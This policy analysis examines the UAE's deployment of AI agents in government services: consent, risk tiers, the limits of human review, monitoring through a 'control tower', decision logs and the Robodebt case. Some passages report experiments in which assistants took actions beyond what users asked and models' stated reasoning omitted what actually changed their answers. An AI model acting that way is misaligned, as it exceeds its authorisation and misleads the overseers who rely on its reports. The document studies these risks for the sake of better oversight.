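The guide tells designers to explain the steps to the user and get the user's consent before any action. The assistant then works through government systems, reports what it has done and flags anything the user must do. If a case is exceptional or the technology fails, a specialised employee should be able to take over with full details of the request and the completed steps, so the user does not have to start again. Users should also be able to ask questions, correct the result or object to it.

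This protects people from an assistant that acts without their knowledge. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to renew her driving licence, and it finds an unpaid fine. If the assistant follows the guide, it will ask her before paying the fine, which she may intend to dispute. Otherwise, it might pay the fine to complete the renewal.

But the applicant's consent allows the assistant to file her application, not the ministry to grant it. Consent also does not protect people who never asked for a service. The tax authority, for example, will not seek a company's agreement before fining it. The guide is about services that people request, so consent, its strongest safeguard, does not cover the penalties and cancellations where agents could do the most harm.

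The UAE Government portal also promises human support "when needed". This is a real safeguard if users can ask for an employee at any point. If the agent decides, it may misunderstand a case and not recognise that it needs help. Bin Tuleiah also expects a true agent to handle exceptional cases itself. Some are technical, such as a failed payment that needs a second attempt. Others require an exception to the rules, which is usually left to an official's discretion.

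### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

Outside the federal government, the emirates probably set their own rules for choosing tasks and approving decisions.

Dubai chooses tasks for AI agents partly through competition between ideas. In October 2026 the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, announced a programme to develop public services with agentic AI. It involves 33 government entities, according to Al Bayan. The programme is part of the Dubai Future Accelerators, which since 2016 have matched public bodies with technology companies that propose solutions to their problems. This is a good way to find tasks that public bodies want done and companies can do. People whose applications an agent might refuse have no obvious role in the arrangement, so they depend on the entity that sets the problem to consider their interests.

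Digital Dubai, the body in charge of the emirate's digital government, released a white paper in April on a planning method called the AI Integration Matrix Framework. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* describes the aim as moving from standalone projects to a connected system. The framework sorts AI uses into four functional areas and includes ethical safeguards, according to Annahar's *Dubai launches unified AI integration framework to connect government services* (2026). Sorting by function helps entities share tools and avoid buying the same one twice. It helps less in deciding who must approve a use, because one function can include both giving out opening hours and rejecting an application. Dubai has had ethics guidelines and a self-assessment tool since 2019, but both are voluntary.

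Abu Dhabi aims to automate all government processes under its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, a more ambitious target than the federal government's. The Department of Government Enablement leads the strategy. Gulf News reports that the emirate is working with OpenAI and making its government rules readable by AI. Machine-readable rules suit decisions that follow mechanically from fixed conditions, but translating a rule for a machine can involve judgement. Someone has to decide what "suitable premises" means in terms a program can check, and that choice will affect every later applicant. An official with legal authority should therefore approve the translation, even if nobody approves the individual renewals that follow from it.

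Abu Dhabi's services app, TAMM, also has a feature called AutoGov that handles recurring tasks such as licence renewals and bill payments. Users can agree once, and the app then does these tasks without asking again. The federal guide calls for consent before any action, which suggests that users should approve each one, though it could also mean one consent to a whole plan. A standing permission saves effort, but a user who gave it a year ago may no longer want the licence renewed.

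### Sorting tasks by value and by harm

On 24 April 2026, the day after the UAE announced its plan, the World Economic Forum published *Making Agentic AI Work for Government*, which sets out a method for choosing tasks. The method covers government activities regardless of which department performs them. Checking eligibility, for example, is much the same in a licensing office and a benefits office. The method is meant to identify activities that combine high potential with manageable complexity, and the risks that governments must manage before using agents at scale. Otherwise, according to the paper, governments could invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that fail to scale.

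The World Economic Forum's UAE case is an AI-powered assistant for government human resources. Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation* says the Forum presents it as a leading international model. Human resources is a sensible place to start by the Forum's criteria, because many requests are frequent and simple, such as a salary certificate or a leave balance, and a mistake usually affects a colleague who can easily have it fixed. But the same office also handles dismissals and disciplinary cases, and an agent's success with salary certificates is not evidence that it can handle those.

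Value and complexity show where an agent is worth having, but they are a poor guide to who should approve its decisions, because a simple, frequent task can have serious effects. Canada's federal government instead classifies automated decisions by their effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire before launching a system and to publish the results. The answers determine which of four levels the system is assigned, ranging from minor, brief effects to severe, irreversible ones. A system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

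The Canadian scale links the risk class directly to the form of review, so an official who knows the level also knows whether a person has to decide. The UAE Cabinet's general controls could make the same link. The scale has two weaknesses. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the level describes the system as a whole, so a routine case and a delicate one may receive the same treatment.

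### A password reset, a licence renewal and a visa cancellation

The table applies the decree-law's factors to particular tasks. It divides the tasks in a reasonable way that fits the law as summarised, but no UAE authority has issued this division.

| Task | Main danger | Who agrees beforehand | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | A stranger takes over the account | The account holder, through a second device | Unusual resets |
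| Licence renewal, granted | An unqualified trader keeps operating | Nobody | A random sample |
| Licence renewal, refused | A business has to close | An official | A sample of the official's decisions |
| Visa cancellation at an employer's request | Someone wrongly loses the right to stay | An official, after the worker has had a chance to respond | All complaints |
| Visa cancellation on the authority's initiative | The same | An official with the legal power to cancel | All cases |

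A password reset that goes well changes nobody's legal position. Resets are frequent, simple and easy to reverse, and a technical support agent might do them. The danger is fraud, and an official's approval may do little to prevent it. In 2025 the American company Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, alleging that help-desk staff had reset passwords for a hacker without checking who was calling. A message to the account holder's phone is a better check than an official's signature. A login that lets a resident sign legal documents also needs much stronger proof of identity than one for a training website.

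It makes sense to handle renewals of the licence differently from refusals. If the trader meets every condition, automatic renewal saves time and gives the trader what they applied for. Officials should still check a sample of renewals, because the public has an interest in catching wrong approvals, such as one for a restaurant whose safety certificate has expired. Officials should approve refusals before they are issued, even where the law permits an agent to issue them. There should be far fewer refusals than renewals, so the extra work is limited.

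Judging a task by its value and complexity is most misleading for visa cancellations. Employers in the UAE usually apply to cancel a worker's residence visa when the worker leaves the job. Judged by value and complexity, the task is ideal for an agent, since staff handle many such requests and each takes little more than a form and a few checks. But once a grace period ends, the worker must leave the country unless they have another legal basis to stay, and family members whose visas depend on the worker's may have to go too. The employer might have entered the wrong passport number or filed the request during a wage dispute. On the Canadian scale, this decision would probably be at one of the levels at which a person must decide.

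The federal authority for identity and citizenship already uses AI to speed up visa applications, residence permits and work authorisations, according to O'Neill's Gulf News commentary *Agentic AI*. An error in handling an application usually delays someone's plans, but wrongly cancelling a visa can uproot a family, even though both tasks may draw on the same records.

If the authority cancels a visa on its own initiative, for example because it judges someone a threat to public order, it is probably using a discretionary power, and the decree-law reserves such decisions for an official. But if an employer requests the cancellation and the rules require the authority to cancel once the paperwork is complete, the decision involves no discretion, and an agent could make it unless immigration law expressly forbids this. The requirement of proportionate review would then be the worker's main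 protection against an automatic cancellation. The authority itself would decide what is proportionate, at least until the Cabinet issues its controls.

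## How much human review can catch

The argument that human review makes an agent's decisions safe assumes that the reviewer has enough time, sees the relevant facts, can tell a wrong decision from a right one, and is free to overrule the agent. Suppose an agent proposes to refuse a trader's licence renewal because of a fine the trader paid last week. To prevent the mistake, an official must open the file, find proof of the payment, recognise that the refusal is wrong and send it back. If the official fails at any of these steps, the trader is wrongly refused with the official's approval.

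Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed the argument before governments had AI agents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that any of these approaches worked, because people accepted bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. He added that the policies gave a "false sense of security", since a government could justify using a poor system by pointing to a reviewer who could not correct it.

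### Two million decisions a day

Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, according to The National. The article does not define "decision". Two million a day would be 730 million a year, more than twice the 308 million digital transactions that federal entities completed in 2025. The count therefore probably includes work for emirate governments, small steps such as sorting a document, or both.

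If each of the two million daily decisions needed a minute of review, the work would take about 33,000 hours a day, or about 4,200 people working eight-hour days. To cover weekends and leave, the government would need about 6,800 employees, roughly one in twelve of its federal staff. The table also uses an invented error rate of one wrong decision in a thousand.

| Form of review | Decisions read per day | People needed per day | Errors among the decisions read |
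|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, ten minutes each | 2,000,000 | 42,000 | 2,000 |
| Every decision, one minute each | 2,000,000 | 4,200 | 2,000 |
| A 1 per cent sample, ten minutes each | 20,000 | 420 | About 20 |
| A 1 per cent sample, one minute each | 20,000 | 42 | About 20 |

The sample is affordable and good for measuring errors. On roughly 19 days out of 20 it would contain between 11 and 29 errors, so the government could estimate the daily total at between 1,100 and 2,900. But reviewing the sample would correct few errors, because about 1,980 of the day's 2,000 would be outside it. The people affected would have to notice those themselves.

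Even reviewers with enough hours can run out of attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop looking closely at them. It is a position paper that draws on other researchers' work and includes no experiment of its own. Still, it explains why a ministry can't work out how many decisions its staff can review from the available time alone, since a reviewer will probably give the last file of the afternoon less thought than the first.

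### What the reviewer can see

An official who checks an agent's work often starts from the agent's own account of it, such as a summary or a log of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

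In the opening study, employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any point. Not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but the basket contained only two.

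The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the result gives little support to the idea that a better display will solve the problem. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A refusal letter with tidy reasons could reassure an official in the same way.

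If the fines register is out of date, the agent and the official will both read the same wrong entry for the trader, and the official will confirm the refusal no matter how long or carefully they check. The official needs a second source, such as a payment receipt, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the trader. The Cabinet's shared-data policy, however, will leave reviewers with fewer independent records to compare.

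In a case from British social care, human review caught an AI error because the reviewer went back to the original text. A public employee interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary said "something completely different". The interviewee said that the person assessed might not have received the right care plan if the social worker hadn't checked. This is a single second-hand account, but it describes good conditions for review, because a professional had one document in one case to check and could compare the summary with the original.

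### Telling a wrong decision from a right one

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

One recent experiment is close to the work of an official who must approve everything an agent does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the person had asked for. A group of 34 had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 excessive ones, or 40 per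 cent, and denied about 6 per cent of the required ones. They spent an average of eight seconds on each action, far less than the minute assumed above.

Some of these approvals were harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Nothing real was at stake, so participants may have been less careful than an official would be.

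If officials performed at the same rates on Presight's two million decisions, they would stop about 1,200 of the 2,000 errors and wrongly reject about 118,000 correct decisions. Trained officials should do better than people in an 11-minute simulation, but some imbalance is hard to avoid when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly rejects only 1% of correct decisions would still reject about ten correct decisions for every error among the two million.

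Some errors are also hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers tracked their gaze and physiological signals as well as their results. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not reveal the fault, and others misread the evidence of it. In a licensing office, a silent defect might be a well-written refusal letter that applies last year's insurance rule.

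Expertise seems to help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US general public with the military academy at West Point. Participants were asked to identify something, then saw advice and could change their answer. The paper reports automation bias, meaning a switch to a wrong recommendation, at 9.0 per cent for the public (143 instances) and 3.9 per cent for West Point (20 instances). Both rates are much lower than Yan's 40 per cent, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Participants also formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an official who receives a finished refusal doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its answer first. A ministry could have officials decide some cases before they see the agent's answer, as participants did in the experiment.

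The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine earlier experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Officials who know licensing law may therefore catch more errors than the laboratory results suggest.

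But experts can also fail by overruling good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail decisions in a US city where an algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to a 2024 summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When compared at the same overall release rate, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

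The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked, such as whether a defendant misused drugs or could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted more to dramatic events. They released fewer other defendants for some time after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

European professionals also ignored much of the advice they received. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose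 that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead to it.

This later work confirms Green's main finding that people are poor judges of when to follow a machine. It also shows that the size of the problem depends on the reviewer and the task, and that a minority of reviewers add real value. The studies of agents identify a further difficulty, which was smaller with risk scores. Reviewers have to check a long series of steps as well as a result.

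Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after the agency had shown evidence that the proposed human oversight works and the public had reviewed and approved its case. A ministry could gather such evidence by adding decisions it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many of them officials catch. The suitability check in the AI decree-law, as summarised, concerns the system and does not mention the people who review its decisions.

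A good test result may not last. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays and code. The concern still seems reasonable for the UAE, where the first officials to review an agent's tax work will have done that work themselves, but their successors may never have audited a company without an agent.

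### Freedom to overrule

An official with the legal power to reject an agent's proposal may still not use it, partly because of the effort involved. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, found that participants became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. If an official can approve a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it, the ministry should expect fewer reversals. Asking for a short reason in both cases could make the effort more equal. The same experiment found that people sceptical of AI detected more errors, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much.

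The UAE programme directly links training in agentic AI to promotions, appointments and performance evaluation, Aletihad reported in May. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have both launched awards for staff who build effective agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. These incentives make sense for a programme that needs people to learn new tools. But an official who rejects many of an agent's decisions slows down a project that colleagues may hope will win a prize, and may be blamed if the agent turns out to be right.

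Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals after the European experiment suggest how staff might respond. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the research for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

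A ministry could give reviewers such guidance at little cost. For licence refusals, it might tell officials to reject the agent's proposal whenever the trader has produced a document that contradicts the register. It could also tell officials the correct outcome of past cases. Without that information, an official who overrules the agent 50 times a month cannot learn whether those decisions resemble those of the better or the weaker judges.

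### Ten times faster and 100 per cent more accurate

The strategy and governance track is meant to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent, but these targets have no official definition.

To measure speed, the government has to decide when to start and stop counting. Suppose the target for a permit is 20 working days from a complete application to the first answer. An agent that answers in two days meets the target, even if it wrongly refuses the permit and the applicant spends two months getting the refusal reversed. The measurement includes that delay only if the government counts the time to the final outcome.

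A tenfold increase in speed also limits the time available for review. If officials spend four of the 20 days considering the case, and an agent does everything else instantly, the decision will still take four days, which is only five times faster. In general, if review takes a share *s* of the original time and doesn't change, the whole process can become at most 1/*s* times faster. A tenfold gain is possible only if review took no more than a tenth of the original time, or if officials now review faster or review fewer cases. The target therefore puts pressure on officials to cut back the review that is supposed to make faster decisions acceptable. Monitoring decisions live or reviewing them later would relieve that pressure, but decisions would then take effect unchecked.

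Accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answer. An examiner can recalculate a late filing penalty, but a decision that involves discretion may have several lawful outcomes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the European Union's rules, describes the same problem in hiring. A supplier may define fairness by a statistical measure, while courts applying non-discrimination law consider the context of each case. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer has relied too much on the machine.

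The government could interpret a 100 per cent improvement as halving the number of errors. To test this, experienced officials could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the original outcome. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 2,300 cases from before the change and as many from after it. The government should set aside the files for the earlier cases before agents take over the work.

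Two easier measures would be misleading. Counting successful complaints would miss everyone who did not complain, and measuring how often reviewers agreed with the agent would give a perfect score to officials who approved everything without reading it.

### The case against approving every step

Human officials also make mistakes, so an agent needs to be compared with the officials it replaces, not with perfect decisions. In the bail study, most judges made the outcome worse when they overrode the algorithm, and some let an unrelated crime influence how they treated the next defendant. Software that applies the same rule to every file would not react that way. On this view, a government that insists on human approval may be adding errors and delay.

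*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) develops this view for government as a whole. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, spoke at the UAE's retreat in May 2026. The paper proposes that agents handle routine cases from start to finish and pass only the most complex or novel ones to human experts. One of its examples is an agent that decides ordinary benefit claims with more than 97 per cent accuracy and explains each decision in plain language. Officials would set the goals, handle exceptions and oversee the most important decisions.

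The paper poses two questions for debate: when does a human in the loop become an "unnecessary overhead", and should governments have to justify insisting on human review? It also calls for people to be able to contest or override high-risk decisions, for every agent to have a legally responsible person or institution, and for services to publish their error rates over time. Adomaitis and Janson, of the Swedish research institute RISE, similarly write that the human role is not "about approving every micro-step" and that people should be able to step in at the right level and time.

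Concentrating review on risky cases would make much better use of officials' time. In the earlier example, 42 people read 20,000 decisions chosen at random and encountered about 20 errors. If the riskiest 1 per cent of decisions contained a quarter of all errors (another invented figure), the same people would encounter 500 by reading those decisions instead. They could also spend longer on cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and those cases may matter more than the total number of errors.

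The proposal depends on the agent, or some other filter, picking out the right cases. An agent that applies an outdated insurance rule has no reason to treat the resulting refusals as unusual, so it may not send any of them to an official. Because the agent is consistent, it will probably repeat the mistake for every trader with the same kind of policy. The ministry can correct all these refusals at once when it finds the fault, which will happen sooner if officials also read a random selection of routine cases. *The Agentic State* says little about faults of this kind. It describes its view of the technology's reliability as relatively optimistic and leaves AI safety and ethics outside its scope.

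Better selection of the actions people review does not necessarily improve their judgement either. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model screened the assistant's 18 actions, let eight harmless ones through and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The 44 people in this group still approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. The small difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer requests made people more careful.

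A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose to allow an action, refuse it or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions. The "refuse" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. A ministry could set similar limits in its own systems, for example by giving an agent's account no permission to cancel visas. An official would then have to cancel them, and would still need time and independent information to decide well.

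## Monitoring agents and correcting their errors

Some wrong decisions will get past every reviewer, and the ministry has to correct them. Suppose that for a week one bank's payments fail to reach the fines register. The register shows those fines as unpaid, so the licensing agent refuses 400 traders who have paid. Officials have to detect that a refusal is wrong, stop the agent from issuing more, undo the effect on the trader, and find everyone else affected by the fault.

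"Error correction" covers several tasks, and a ministry can do one well and fail at the rest. If an official accepts one trader's receipt and renews that licence, the agent may still refuse another trader a minute later. Switching the agent off protects future applicants but leaves 400 shops closed. Reversing a refusal can also take more than changing the record, because the trader may have lost customers or a lease while unlicensed.

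### The control tower

In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, told a panel in Dubai that the federal government has a "control tower" for the AI agents in its services. According to Emarat Al Youm, the system records the agents' actions and decision-making, and AI systems and employees can audit the records continuously. The newspaper says the system is meant to strengthen oversight and reduce the risk of agents deviating from their intended behavior.

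Al Olama also said that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains broader decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). The tower could supply the track record for this if someone checks the decisions in it. An unexamined log of 100,000 renewals shows how much work the agent has done, but not whether its decisions were correct.

It is unclear who runs the tower. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is a likely candidate, since Al Olama chairs it and it ensures that federal entities comply with AI standards, but Dubai Media Office's June account of the authority's functions doesn't mention a control tower. It is also unclear whether contractors must connect the agents they run for ministries to the tower, who may see the records, how long the operators keep them, and whether the tower can halt an agent. The AI decree-law, announced eight weeks later,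 does not appear to settle these points, as its official summary in Al Bayan mentions neither the tower nor any duty to keep logs.

The power to halt an agent matters a great deal because it can prevent harm. The tower's name suggests that it has this power, as an air traffic controller can tell a pilot not to land. Its public description makes it sound more like a flight recorder, which only helps investigators after a crash.

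An AI auditor can read every entry in the log, which no team of employees could do, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Even a very different model would confirm the refusals if it read the same faulty register.

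Employees can look beyond the register if they have the time. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture used that word about keeping a human in the loop. The UAE's training programme should give it more people who can audit agents. But the project also aims to lower operating costs, as Dubai Media Office reported in April, and auditing is an easy cost to cut.

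### Stopping a faulty agent

Sheikh Mohammed has described a government that "operates and serves people around the clock" (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). An agent that works at night and at weekends can make mistakes when nobody is watching. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff notice it at 8 a.m. on Monday, an agent that decides 100 applications an hour will have decided 6,200 with the fault.

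A ministry can shorten this delay with an automatic stop. If the agent normally refuses 2 per cent of applications, for example, the software could suspend refusals whenever the rate passes 4 per cent and let renewals continue. This would probably catch the missing bank payments. It would miss a fault present from the first day, because the normal rate would already include the refusals it caused.

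Someone also needs the authority to stop an agent and decide when it may restart. In Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*, Al Olama says every federal and local government entity has a Chief AI Officer. He calls the role essential for accountability because he "can't oversee every department". These officers could have the authority to stop agents, but they also have to implement the AI strategy, which may make them reluctant to use it. A written rule on when an agent must stop would make that decision easier.

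### What a decision record should contain

If a log listed only outcomes, officials would see that the agent refused 400 licences but little else. They need more detail to find the cause and the people affected.

| Item in the record | Use in the case of the 400 traders |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Shows that the register listed a fine as unpaid that day, even if someone has since corrected it |
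| Version of the rule | Shows which licence conditions the agent applied |
| Version of the model and its instructions | Helps officials rule out a recent update as the cause |
| Tools used and what each returned | Separates a failed lookup from an unpaid fine |
| Action taken and time of notice | Shows when each trader learned of the refusal |
| Person responsible and any reviewer | Identifies who can explain the refusal and correct it |

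To find other people with the same problem, the ministry most needs the agent's inputs. If the log contains these inputs, staff can match the bank's list of payments for that week against the fines that the agent relied on. Otherwise they have to reopen every refusal.

Running the agent again cannot replace a record of the original decision, because a language model may give a different answer the second time and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that made the decision.

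The agent's written explanation belongs in the record too, but it may not show what caused the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can write out detailed reasoning and omit the fact that changed its answer.

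Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), traced the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. Some steps estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

A licensing agent might similarly cite an unpaid fine as its reason for a refusal when the wording of the trader's letter had changed the outcome. Auditors can test for this much as Chen and colleagues did, by removing the fine from a copy of the file, running the agent many times and checking whether the refusals disappear. For fixed conditions, it is simpler to have a conventional program check them and to use the language model only to read documents. The program's log then shows which condition the trader failed.

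### Official records and limits on access

Dubai Media Office reports that the April 2026 policy making digital records the official source of core data also provides for a comprehensive guide to the records and continuous data quality. The data-sharing policy approved with it covers federal and local entities and the private sector.

A single official record makes some corrections easier. Once a clerk marks the trader's fine as paid, every entity that reads the register gets the right information, whereas separate copies could stay wrong for years. But correcting the entry does not reopen decisions that agents based on the old one. The ministry has to look for those separately, and it can do so only if it has logged which entries each decision used.

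Official status may also make an error harder to prove. If a trader's bank receipt contradicts the register the government has designated as its source, a licensing official may feel bound to follow the register until the body that keeps it changes the entry. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority manages government data to ensure its quality, so it could set a deadline for such corrections and let officials suspend a refusal while a correction is pending. Its published functions are too general to show whether it will do so.

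Applicants may also have fewer chances to notice a wrong entry. The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has redesigned 19 services for Mira, the planned personal assistant. In a package that combines 15 services, the number of form fields customers must complete fell from 275 to zero, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. The assistant retrieves and verifies the data instead. People who type in their own details see them and can notice mistakes. The assistant could keep this check by showing customers the data it has found and asking them to confirm it.

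According to Al Bayan's summary, the AI decree-law allows federal entities to give AI systems access to data and documents only for an authorised purpose, and requires them to respect the documents' classification and any restrictions on circulation. Entities must also take technical and organisational measures against unauthorised access, use, disclosure and alteration. A licensing agent could therefore check the fines register, but could not check the owner's medical file without a reason connected to the licence. The rule on alteration matters because an agent that can write to a shared register can pass its mistakes to every entity that reads the register.

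These limits make it difficult for the control tower to store the inputs to every decision, which would include tax returns, hospital letters and passport details from across the government. Auditors need that material to find errors, but a large central collection would attract attackers and curious officials. The tower could store a reference to each document and leave the document with the ministry, as long as the ministry preserves the version that the agent read.

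### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows how much harm a single fault can do when officials know about it and carry on. The scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI agents.

Australian welfare payments depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The scheme took annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. The year's earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the calculation made it look as if the worker had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless people could disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips several years old.

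According to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Australian government wrongly raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not support a debt under the scheme. The government did not appeal or change its method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and announced refunds in May 2020.

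On top of refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in a settlement the court approved in 2021. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission also heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides.

The worst failure was not stopping the scheme sooner, because the people who recognised the fault could not make the department act. Refunds were late for the same reason. Once the government had decided to pay, it was more successful at finding the other cases, because it could identify about 470,000 debts from its own files. If it had kept those files for only six months, the minimum the European Union's AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems, it would have lost most of the evidence.

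If the UAE's control tower records inputs and keeps them for years, it would make it easier to find people affected by a fault like Robodebt's. But it might do little to detect or stop such a fault, because its stated aim is to reduce the risk of agents leaving their set path, and the Robodebt software followed its path exactly. An alarm for unusual volumes would not have helped either, because officials had deliberately raised the number of checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

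The decree-law's duty to assess a system's risks and suitability before and during use is more relevant. A proper assessment would have shown that the averaging formula did not match the welfare statute. But each federal entity assesses its own system, and the Australian departments went ahead despite their lawyers' warning. An individual's right to appeal would not be enough, since the tribunal's 2017 ruling settled one case and left the method in use.

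The summary does not mention a duty to suspend an agent after a ruling against it or to reopen similar decisions. The Cabinet could include such a duty in its general controls. For example, if a court or official finds that an agent's refusal relied on a faulty rule or record, the entity could have 30 days to find and correct every decision that relied on it, without waiting for complaints.

### When agents fail or come under attack

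An agent can also stop working. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline, some of them for weeks. The fire also destroyed a shared drive of officials' work files that had no backup. The UAE plans to keep most of its agentic systems inside government infrastructure, and the industry ministry's system for Mira keeps all its data in the country. This gives the government more control over the data, but the government needs a second site to keep services running after a fire.

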